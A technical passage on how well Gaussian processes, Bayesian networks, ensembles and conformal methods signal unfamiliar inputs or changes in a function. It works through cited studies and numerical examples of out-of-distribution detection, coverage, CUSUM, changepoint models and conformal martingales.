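*The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues, 2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about GPs. It compared a GP with Bayesian neural networks and with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages repeated predictions made with random units switched off. Each method was trained to separate two clusters of points in the plane. The GP was uncertain everywhere far from the clusters, while the other methods were uncertain only near the boundary between the two classes.

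A Bayesian classifier can stay confident far from its data. Suppose it turns a score wx into a probability, and its posterior for w has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At x = 10, the score has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. At x = 1,000, these are 2,000 and 500. Both grow in proportion to x, so the mean score stays four standard deviations above zero. As x increases, the probability of the favoured class, averaged over the posterior, therefore approaches 99.997% rather than the 50% that would express ignorance.

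Liu and colleagues found the same difference on images. They trained the methods on handwritten 0s and 1s, then took one image of each and changed the pixels gradually along a straight line from one to the other, continuing past both ends. Every method was uncertain halfway between the two images, but only the GP was uncertain past the ends.

The comparison favours the GP less than it first appears. The GP used 20 features that an ordinary neural network had learned from the images, rather than the raw images. Dropout also gave higher uncertainty for unfamiliar digits, with an average between 0.33 and 0.50 for the digits 2 to 9, compared with 0.04 for 0s and 0.02 for 1s. It did less well with photographs. After training on the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 data set, a network with dropout still gave confident labels to many images from another data set, CIFAR-100.

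The measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when both classes are equally likely. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) object that this entropy also rises for a familiar but ambiguous image, such as a badly written digit. They recommend measuring the disagreement among networks instead.

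Liu and colleagues also proved that a GP classifier's probability approaches one half if the kernel assigns the new input almost no similarity to any training input. They note that if the kernel overestimates the similarity, the GP can fail to detect that the input is unfamiliar. The theorem does not show how to find a kernel that measures similarity correctly, which is the hard part for images.

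### Putting a Gaussian process on learned features

Some networks learn features from the data and pass them to a GP, which makes the prediction. The aim is to combine a network's accuracy on complicated inputs with a GP's error bars. This requires the model to be distance-aware, meaning that its uncertainty grows with the distance between a new input and the training inputs. According to *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Popescu, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), a model is distance-aware if its final layer is distance-aware, as a GP is, and if distances between the features reflect distances between the original inputs. This account follows the 2020 paper that introduced one network of this kind, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP).

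Ordinary training does not ensure the second condition. Suppose the ring-road planner's records include snowfall, but it never snowed in the recorded months. Snowfall does not help explain the recorded journey times, so the network may learn to ignore it. If it does, a day with heavy snow gets the same features as a dry day with the same traffic, and the GP gives both days the same narrow error bar. This failure is called feature collapse. Liu and colleagues report that van Amersfoort and others demonstrated it in 2021 and proposed a remedy called DUE.

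Both SNGP and DUE use a network that is bi-Lipschitz, which means that for any two inputs

c‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ C‖x − x′‖,

where φ(x) stands for the features of x, and c and C are positive constants. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart. One way to enforce it is to let each layer add a correction to its input and to limit how fast the correction can change. If the correction changes by at most 0.9 times the distance between two inputs, it can cancel at most 90% of that distance, so at least a tenth remains.

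Over ten such layers, however, the guaranteed share falls to 0.1¹⁰, or one part in ten billion. The actual share may be much larger, but a guarantee this weak still allows a new input to land very close to familiar ones. If the network also reduces the number of dimensions, no guarantee can hold for all inputs, because any continuous function from 784 pixels to 20 features gives some different images the same features.

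Even a network that preserved distances perfectly would still have the problem that D'Angelo and Henning found with images, because it would preserve pixel distances between images, which are a poor measure of how much their content differs. Preserving distance is more useful for the planner, since a snowy day would stay apart from the dry ones and get a wider error bar.

Popescu and colleagues used GPs throughout the network, not only in the last layer, and trained it to label tissue in brain scans. Its uncertainty estimates were better than those of earlier Bayesian networks at detecting scans with abnormalities such as tumours. Detection was possible because a tumour changes the scan itself, which makes the input unfamiliar.

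### Is model uncertainty the right measure?

A more recent objection applies even to a perfect Bayesian network. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that being uncertain about a label is not the same as being unlike the training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. The uncertainty about which model is right also shrinks with more training data, although the aeroplane remains just as unfamiliar.

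Suppose a model assumes a straight line through the origin, y = wx, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and all training inputs are at −1 or 1. After n measurements, the standard deviation of the slope is about 1/√n, so the standard deviation of the prediction at x = 100 is about 100/√n. This is 10 with 100 measurements and 0.1 with a million. The error bar shrinks by a factor of 100 even though x = 100 is just as far outside the training range in both cases.

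This is correct if the function is a straight line, because the slope determines its value everywhere. If the function bends or jumps at x = 50, a million measurements between −1 and 1 only narrow the error bars around the wrong prediction.

Karvonen and Oates showed that a GP with the squared exponential kernel also behaves this way, but one with the roughest Matérn kernel does not. D'Angelo and Henning likewise point out that uncertainty can remain outside the region of the data, even with infinite data. The objection is therefore strongest for models with a fixed number of parameters and for very smooth kernels.

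One response is to build the desired uncertainty into the prior. D'Angelo and Henning discuss methods that choose a prior over weights so that the network behaves like a given GP, but these methods need a list of the inputs at which the network should match the GP. An analyst who does not know where the unfamiliar inputs will lie cannot easily write that list.

In standard Bayesian regression, a new input without its output does not change the posterior over the weights. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, use an adaptive prior that depends on the new inputs as well as the training inputs. A new input far from the training data then widens the distribution over the weights, and so widens the error bar. To learn how much wider to make it, the method draws small random samples from the training data, whose chance differences imitate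 shifts in the inputs.

This addresses the objection that uncertainty vanishes with more data, and it needs no list of unfamiliar inputs. But the new inputs are the same whether or not the function jumps among them, so the two-worlds argument still applies. Samples of the training data also cannot simulate a jump that those data do not contain.

### A benchmark on photographs

The 2021 experiments used small networks and simple images. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested many newer methods on a more realistic task. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, and took ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as the familiar data. For the far-OOD test, which uses images very unlike the training data, they used two sets: pictures of textures, and photographs of plants and animals from the website iNaturalist. They scored each method by AUROC, averaged over three runs.

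Several methods clearly beat a single ordinary network, including deep ensembles and CreRL, which predicts a set of plausible probability distributions instead of one. Evidential networks, which are designed to predict their own uncertainty in a single pass, were among the worst. Uncertainty about the model can therefore help to recognise unfamiliar photographs, despite the objection that it measures the wrong thing, but how well it works depends heavily on the method.

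The advantage was smaller in a test on familiar photographs, where the task was to set aside the predictions most likely to be wrong and the single network was highly competitive. Uncertainty was also a poor guide for choosing new training examples on two tabular data sets, where most methods did not beat an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples. Hofman and colleagues caution that the ranking of methods can change considerably between data sets.

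An AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so dividing every error bar by 100 would leave it unchanged. A high AUROC therefore does not show that the error bars are wide enough, and checking that requires a test of coverage.

### Error bars for a fusion reactor

In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) measured coverage for a network that could one day help to control a tokamak, a fusion device in which magnetic fields hold a ring of hot plasma. The plasma can become unstable and move up or down towards the wall, and the network predicts how fast this movement would grow. It takes 35 milliseconds on one processor core, while a detailed physics program takes about three minutes for the same calculation.

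The training data combined measured plasma states from Alcator C-Mod, an experimental tokamak, with simulated states for SPARC, a newer design. The physics program supplied the correct growth rate for every state. Kumar and colleagues trained a deep ensemble of five networks and based their intervals on how much the five predictions differed. The last row of the table contains SPARC states with an especially tall plasma or high pressure.

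| Test states | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| C-Mod | 89.2% | 94.1% |
| SPARC | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| Extreme SPARC states | 81.4% | 88.7% |

The intervals widened for the less familiar states, but not enough. For the extreme states, the 90% intervals missed 18.6% of the growth rates, almost twice the expected 10%. Lawal and colleagues found a similar pattern for deep ensembles on engineering data, where coverage fell much more.

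The spread of the five predictions was still useful for deciding which predictions to check. The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of test states with the smallest spread and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the largest. The spread also tended to grow with distance from the average training input (rank correlation 0.73).

Kumar and colleagues also trained the networks on C-Mod alone and applied them to SPARC states whose main parameters, such as the plasma's height relative to its width, overlapped with C-Mod's. The average error was 18.7 per second, compared with 8.1 for networks trained on both devices. A warning rule based on the spread flagged 67% of these states, compared with 12% after training on both. The rule therefore gave some warning that the device was missing from the training data, but it failed to flag a third of the states.

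### Familiar inputs with new outputs

All of these tests measure how a model responds to unfamiliar inputs: points away from two clusters, photographs of textures, scans with tumours or plasma states from another device. None tests what happens when the inputs stay familiar but the function changes, as when a rival opens across from the ice-cream kiosk. The members of an ensemble trained on the old sales would still all predict close to the old figure, and a network that preserved distances perfectly would correctly place a new day at 25 °C among the old ones, so neither would warn of the change.

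The same could happen with the fusion surrogate. The physics program supplied the growth rates for both training and testing, so the coverage figures measure how often the intervals contain the program's results, not the growth rates of a real plasma. Kumar and colleagues state that the intervals leave out errors in the program and in its model of the vessel. If the walls of the finished SPARC conducted electricity differently from the simulated ones, a plasma state like those in the training data could have a different growth rate. The five networks would still agree, because they were all trained on results from the same program.

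## Can a change be detected once outcomes start to arrive?

A jump that left no trace in the training data does affect the first outcome observed beyond it. An analyst can then divide the prediction error by the model's stated standard deviation, which must include any measurement noise, and calculate how often a correct model would be that far off. Because the observed data now depend on whether there was a jump, Bayes' rule can favour one possibility over the other.

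In the two-point example, an outcome of 1 in the middle of the gap is an error of 5.7 standard deviations, which a correct model would almost never produce. At x = 3.5, where the standard deviation is 1.00, the same outcome is an error of one standard deviation, and a correct model makes errors at least that large about a third of the time. The test is therefore most sensitive where the error bars are narrow. This helps it detect a change in the function, because the error bars are narrowest at familiar inputs. If the ice-cream kiosk sells 100 when the model predicted 200 with a standard deviation of 20, the error is five standard deviations on the first day.

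Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, treat an error of more than two standard deviations as a sign of conflict between the model and the function. A correct model makes about one such error in 20 predictions, so they suggest checking an isolated one with a few more observations nearby. mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, a guide to checking GPs fitted to computer simulations, gives common cut-offs for such tests. A result in the most extreme 5% at either end of its expected distribution suggests a failure, and one in the most extreme 0.1% is clear evidence of it.

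### Checking several errors together

The errors of a GP at neighbouring inputs are correlated, so checking them one at a time can miss a problem. Bastos and O'Hagan combine them into the Mahalanobis distance,

D = eᵀV⁻¹e,

where e is the column of errors and V is the table of their covariances under the model. For m test points, D should be about m. If the errors are uncorrelated, D is the sum of the squared standardised errors.

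Suppose we add outcomes at x = 10 and x = 10.1 to the two-point example. Both inputs are far from the training data, so each value has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.995. If the outcomes are 0 and 1, neither is surprising alone. But given the value 0 at x = 10, the model predicts a value within about 0.2 of 0 at x = 10.1, so D is about 100 when its expected value is 2. Two nearby outcomes can therefore reveal a jump between them even where the error bars are widest.

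Bastos and O'Hagan fitted a GP to 20 points from a function of two inputs and tested it on 25 more. The 95% intervals contained 23 of the 25 outputs, and the squared standardised errors added up to 24.4, both consistent with a sound model. But D, which also allows for correlations between the errors, was 70.4, compared with an expected value of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.4. After allowing for the correlations, the largest errors were at small values of the first input, where the function rises steeply. When the model was refitted with the test points and five extra points, the length scale for that input fell from 0.24 to 0.18, and a new test showed much less conflict between the model and the data. This function was smooth, but the same check would respond to a jump if some test points were near it. Bastos and O'Hagan warn that the test inputs must cover the whole region where the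 model will be used.

### A model that retrains absorbs the jump

Many forecasting systems add each outcome to the training data before making the next prediction. As a result, a jump can produce only one large error. Suppose a GP predicts a quantity from the date, using the roughest Matérn kernel with an amplitude of 1, no noise and a correlation of 0.995 between neighbouring days. The quantity has been 0 every day, then jumps to 1 and stays there. The error on the day of the jump is 10 standard deviations. The next day's prediction is 0.995, so the error is only 0.05 standard deviations. Bastos and O'Hagan describe the same effect in their diagnostics, where the first in a group of neighbouring errors may be large while the later ones, which are conditioned on it, may look normal.

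If the kiosk's model uses only the temperature, it can also absorb the change, but more slowly. Sales averaged 200 over the 100 old days at 25 °C. After 20 new days averaging 100, refitting gives an average of 183 and raises the noise standard deviation from 20 to 42. The prediction is still far too high, but the larger noise estimate puts another day with sales of 100 just under two standard deviations below it, inside the 95% interval.

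An analyst can avoid this by recording every standardised error before retraining, or by keeping a copy of the old model for comparison. The date-based model produces only one large recorded error, so the alarm has to respond to that error alone. A model that is not retrained keeps making large errors, which a test can add up.

### Adding up the evidence

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is designed for errors that shift and stay shifted. It compares the probability of each new error z under two distributions, p₀ before the change and p₁ after it:

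S₀ = 0, Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + log(p₁(zₙ)/p₀(zₙ))).

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a deficit that later evidence would have to overcome.

Suppose the standardised errors are independent with a mean of 0, and the change moves their mean to 2. The log-likelihood ratio for an error z is then 2z − 2, which averages −2 before the change and +2 after it. If the first four errors after the change are 2.5, 1.6, 2.2 and 2.9, the running sum rises from 0 to 3.0, 4.2, 6.6 and then 10.4. With a threshold of ln 1000 ≈ 6.9, the alarm goes off at the fourth error, although no single error reached three standard deviations.

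According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), a threshold of ln γ gives at least γ observations on average between false alarms. The average delay is then about ln γ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence for the change in each new observation. For a shift of 2 standard deviations, the divergence is 2²/2 = 2, so with γ = 1,000 the delay is about 6.9/2 ≈ 3.5 observations. CUSUM's running sum usually overshoots the threshold, and a standard correction for this gives a delay of about 4 observations and about 5,000 observations between false alarms.

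| Shift in the errors, standard deviations | Average evidence per observation | Delay, threshold ln 1,000 | Delay, threshold ln 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 | 111 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 28 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the detection delay, but halving the shift quadruples it. Wide error bars therefore slow detection. If an analyst triples every error bar to be safe, a shift of 2 standard deviations becomes one of 0.67, and the delay grows from 3.5 observations to about 31.

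*Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) credits George Moustakides with proving in 1986 that no test has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM for the same average time between false alarms. This limit on delay applies to any stream of data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies it to a language model that starts to make things up partway through a text, and estimates the average evidence at 3.5 per token (a word or part of a word). With 1,000 tokens between false alarms, even a perfect detector would need about two tokens to detect the change.

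These guarantees assume that the analyst knows both distributions. A sum designed for errors that shift upwards stays near zero when they shift downwards, so the kiosk's owner would need a second sum for falling sales. They also assume that the change affects every later observation, which is true of a changed function but not of a jump that affects only some inputs. Each shifted error adds about 2 to the sum, but if only 1 input in 100 falls beyond the jump, the ordinary errors that follow soon bring the sum back to zero. The analyst would have to keep a separate sum for each region of inputs, and would therefore need to suspect already where the jump might be.

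### Tracking the time since the last change

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid having to specify the new distribution exactly. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the time since the last change, and updates these probabilities after each observation:

1. For each run length, predict the next outcome using only the data since that run began.
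2. When the outcome arrives, multiply the probability of each run length by the probability it gave to the outcome.
3. Move a share of each probability to a run length of zero, to allow for a change. This share is the hazard, the assumed chance of a change at each step. The rest moves to a run length one step longer.
4. Rescale the probabilities to add up to one, and average the predictions over them.

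Suppose the kiosk's owner assumes a hazard of 1 in 250 per day. Daily sales under the old regime have an average of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. For the first day of an unknown new regime, the owner assumes an average of 150 and a standard deviation of 60. If sales drop to 100, this outcome is about 63,000 times as probable under the new regime as under the old one, and the probability of a change rises from 0.4% to 99.6% in one day. If sales drop only to 160, the probability of a change rises to 1% after the first day and to about 94% after five such days in a row.

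The error bars also widen once a change is probable, because the prediction then relies on the few observations since the change. Adams and MacKay show this on 4,050 measurements taken down a well, where layers of rock cause abrupt changes in the average. The estimated run length dropped to zero at the visible jumps, and the predictive variance rose immediately afterwards. They also applied the method to daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975 and to British coal mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. In all three cases they compared the results with plots and known events, but did not count false alarms or measure delays.

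Their models treat the observations within a regime as independent. In *Gaussian Process Change Point Models*, Saatçi, Turner and Rasmussen (2010) replaced these models with GPs, so that a regime can contain smooth trends. They tried several versions and scored each by the average negative log probability it gave to the next observation, so lower is better. The table includes the Kalman filter, a standard forecasting method.

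| Data | Test points | Standard GP over time | Kalman filter | Best GP with changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly low water of the Nile | 462 | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.15 |
| Movements of a dancing honeybee | 807 | 8.02 | 4.39 | 4.07 |
| Daily snowfall in Whistler | 13,380 | 1.48 | 1.28 | −1.98 |

The differences on the Nile data are too small to be statistically significant. On the snowfall data, the best changepoint model and the Kalman filter had about the same squared error (0.618 and 0.614), so the large gain came from the error bars, which could adapt to snowstorms and to the dry days between them.

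Saatçi and colleagues tested their model on a recording of a honeybee's waggle dance, which has three stages. The test part of the recording contained 15 switches between stages. With an alarm set at a 95% probability of a change, the alarms matched the switches quite well and came soon after them. A CUSUM with a 5% false positive rate either went off far too many times after a switch or missed it. Saatçi and colleagues also point out that later data can lower their model's probability of a change, whereas CUSUM cannot withdraw an alarm. On stock returns from 1998 to 2008, the model's probability of a change rose briefly several times and then fell.

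Saatçi and colleagues found the original method highly sensitive to the hazard and the other settings, so they learned these settings from training data. The bee training data already contained four switches. The Nile training data covered the years 622 to 821, which include the best-known change in the series, the installation of a new gauge near Cairo in 715. The results are therefore good evidence that the method detects changes of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence that it would detect the first change in a record.

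### Kernels that contain a changepoint

*Sequential Bayesian Prediction in the Presence of Changepoints* (Garnett, Osborne and Roberts, 2009) models the change in the kernel. In the simplest version, one kernel applies before time c and another after it, with zero covariance between values on opposite sides of c, so data from before the change have no effect on predictions after it. Other versions keep some covariance across c but let the length scale, the amplitude or both change there. The prediction treats c as a hyperparameter and averages over its possible values.

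One test used a function whose amplitude grew and whose length scale shrank halfway along. A standard GP kept the settings fitted before the change, and its predictions afterwards were very certain and very inaccurate, even though it received every new outcome. Retraining on the outcomes corrects for a single jump in level, but not for a function that has become permanently rougher. The changepoint GP's standard deviation grew roughly tenfold, in line with the larger amplitude, and its predictions stayed accurate.

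On the Nile data, Garnett and colleagues found a change around the years 720 to 722, shortly after the new gauge was introduced. Their model also flagged several other possible changes, in rough stretches of the data or at unpredictable points. On recordings of brain activity, the model marked the start of an epileptic seizure and then each individual spike within it. They caution that high confidence in the location of a change does not mean the change is large.

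The method considers only a moving window of recent data, usually with one or two possible changes, and works mainly along a single dimension such as time. *Change Surfaces* (2018) notes that most changepoint models require a fairly quick change in one dimension, and that extending them to several dimensions is difficult in theory and in practice. Changepoint models are therefore easier to use for the kiosk, where everything changes on one date, than for a robot arm with 21 inputs and a jump somewhere in that input space.

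### Betting against "no change"

All of these tests need a model of the errors, and a misspecified GP gives them the wrong one. Conformal martingales use only the ranks of the errors. Like conformal intervals, they start by assuming exchangeability, which means a new error is equally likely to have any rank among the earlier ones. The new error's conformal p-value, which is the share of errors at least as large as it, is then spread evenly between 0 and 1.

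Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain the test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each p-value p arrives, chooses a bet that multiplies this wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε equal to −1, 0 or 1.

If nothing has changed, p averages 0.5, so no choice of ε makes a profit on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches c is then at most 1/c, so setting the alarm at a wealth of 100 gives at most a 1% chance of a false alarm. If errors grow after a change, the p-values shrink and the bet ε = −1 starts to make a profit on average.

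Detection is slower without a model. This bet multiplies the wealth by at most 1.5 with each observation, so going from 1 to 100 takes at least 12 observations, even after a change as large as the kiosk's. CUSUM with a correct model would usually detect that change on the first day.

The guarantee is also stronger than CUSUM's. A test set to allow 1,000 observations between false alarms will eventually raise one, but this test most likely never will. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that, under such a guarantee, the detection delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the change.

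Standard conformal martingales do worse than this, partly because they too adapt to the change. Each new error joins the pool that later errors are ranked against, so large errors gradually look ordinary. Some newer versions compare every error with a fixed reference set instead. Another problem is that a gambler can lose money during a long quiet period and have to win it back after the change. Liu, Prinster and Orabona solve this by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, one of whom starts betting at each step, so the one who starts just after the change has no losses to win back.

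### How long detection takes

Prinster and colleagues trained neural networks on three public data sets and measured how long tests took to detect a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. They compared conformal martingales with tests that track how often the model's prediction intervals miss. The first two columns of figures are for tests with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the last two are for tests that average 20,000 observations before a false alarm.

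| Data | Martingale, 1% | Tracking misses, 1% | Martingale, 20,000 | Tracking misses, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingales were more than three times as fast under the stricter guarantee. Their advantage was small under the looser one, and they had none on the bicycle data. An error's rank contains more information than whether the error fell outside an interval, which may explain part of the difference. A business with one outcome a day would need almost four months to collect even 116 observations.

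Liu and colleagues varied how long the model had worked normally before the change. They showed an image classifier 8,000 clean photographs followed by heavily corrupted ones, and compared each photograph with 1,000 reference images. Their method detected the change after a median of 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier method that used a fixed reference set. Within 100 images, their method had detected 82% of the changes, while the earlier method had detected none. In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, the earlier method's median delay was 24 observations when the shift came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations.

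In both papers the researchers introduced the changes themselves, so the detection delays can be used to compare the methods but not to predict how soon a live system would detect a change of unknown size.

### Inputs without outcomes

The image monitor tracked how uncertain the classifier was about each image and did not use outcomes, which here are the correct labels. Liu and colleagues chose this approach because those labels usually arrive late or never. It works for corrupted images because the corruption changes the inputs.

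A monitor of this kind misses a change in the function, such as the change in the kiosk's sales after the rival opens, because the inputs stay the same. It can also raise unnecessary alarms. In one of Prinster and colleagues' tests on medical spending, a standard martingale raised an alarm after the mix of people changed, even though the model's 90% intervals still covered at least 90% of the outcomes.

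Prinster and colleagues therefore run two monitors, one on the inputs alone and one on the errors, which can be computed only once outcomes are known. When the inputs start to change, the error monitor reweights the old examples to match the new mix of inputs. If it then raises no alarm, the change was harmless. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far from the training data for reweighting to help. If only the error monitor raises one, the function itself has probably changed, as when a new strain of bacteria makes an infection more dangerous for children while the patients' ages stay the same.

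Even a fast test needs at least one bad prediction to detect a change, so a planner who relied on the ring-road forecast learns about the jam only when traffic stops. If outcomes take time, more bad predictions follow before the first can be checked. For example, a concrete plant that measures strength after 28 days may pour four weeks of weak concrete before its first failed test. A model can also pass every test for years if the jump is at inputs that have not yet occurred.
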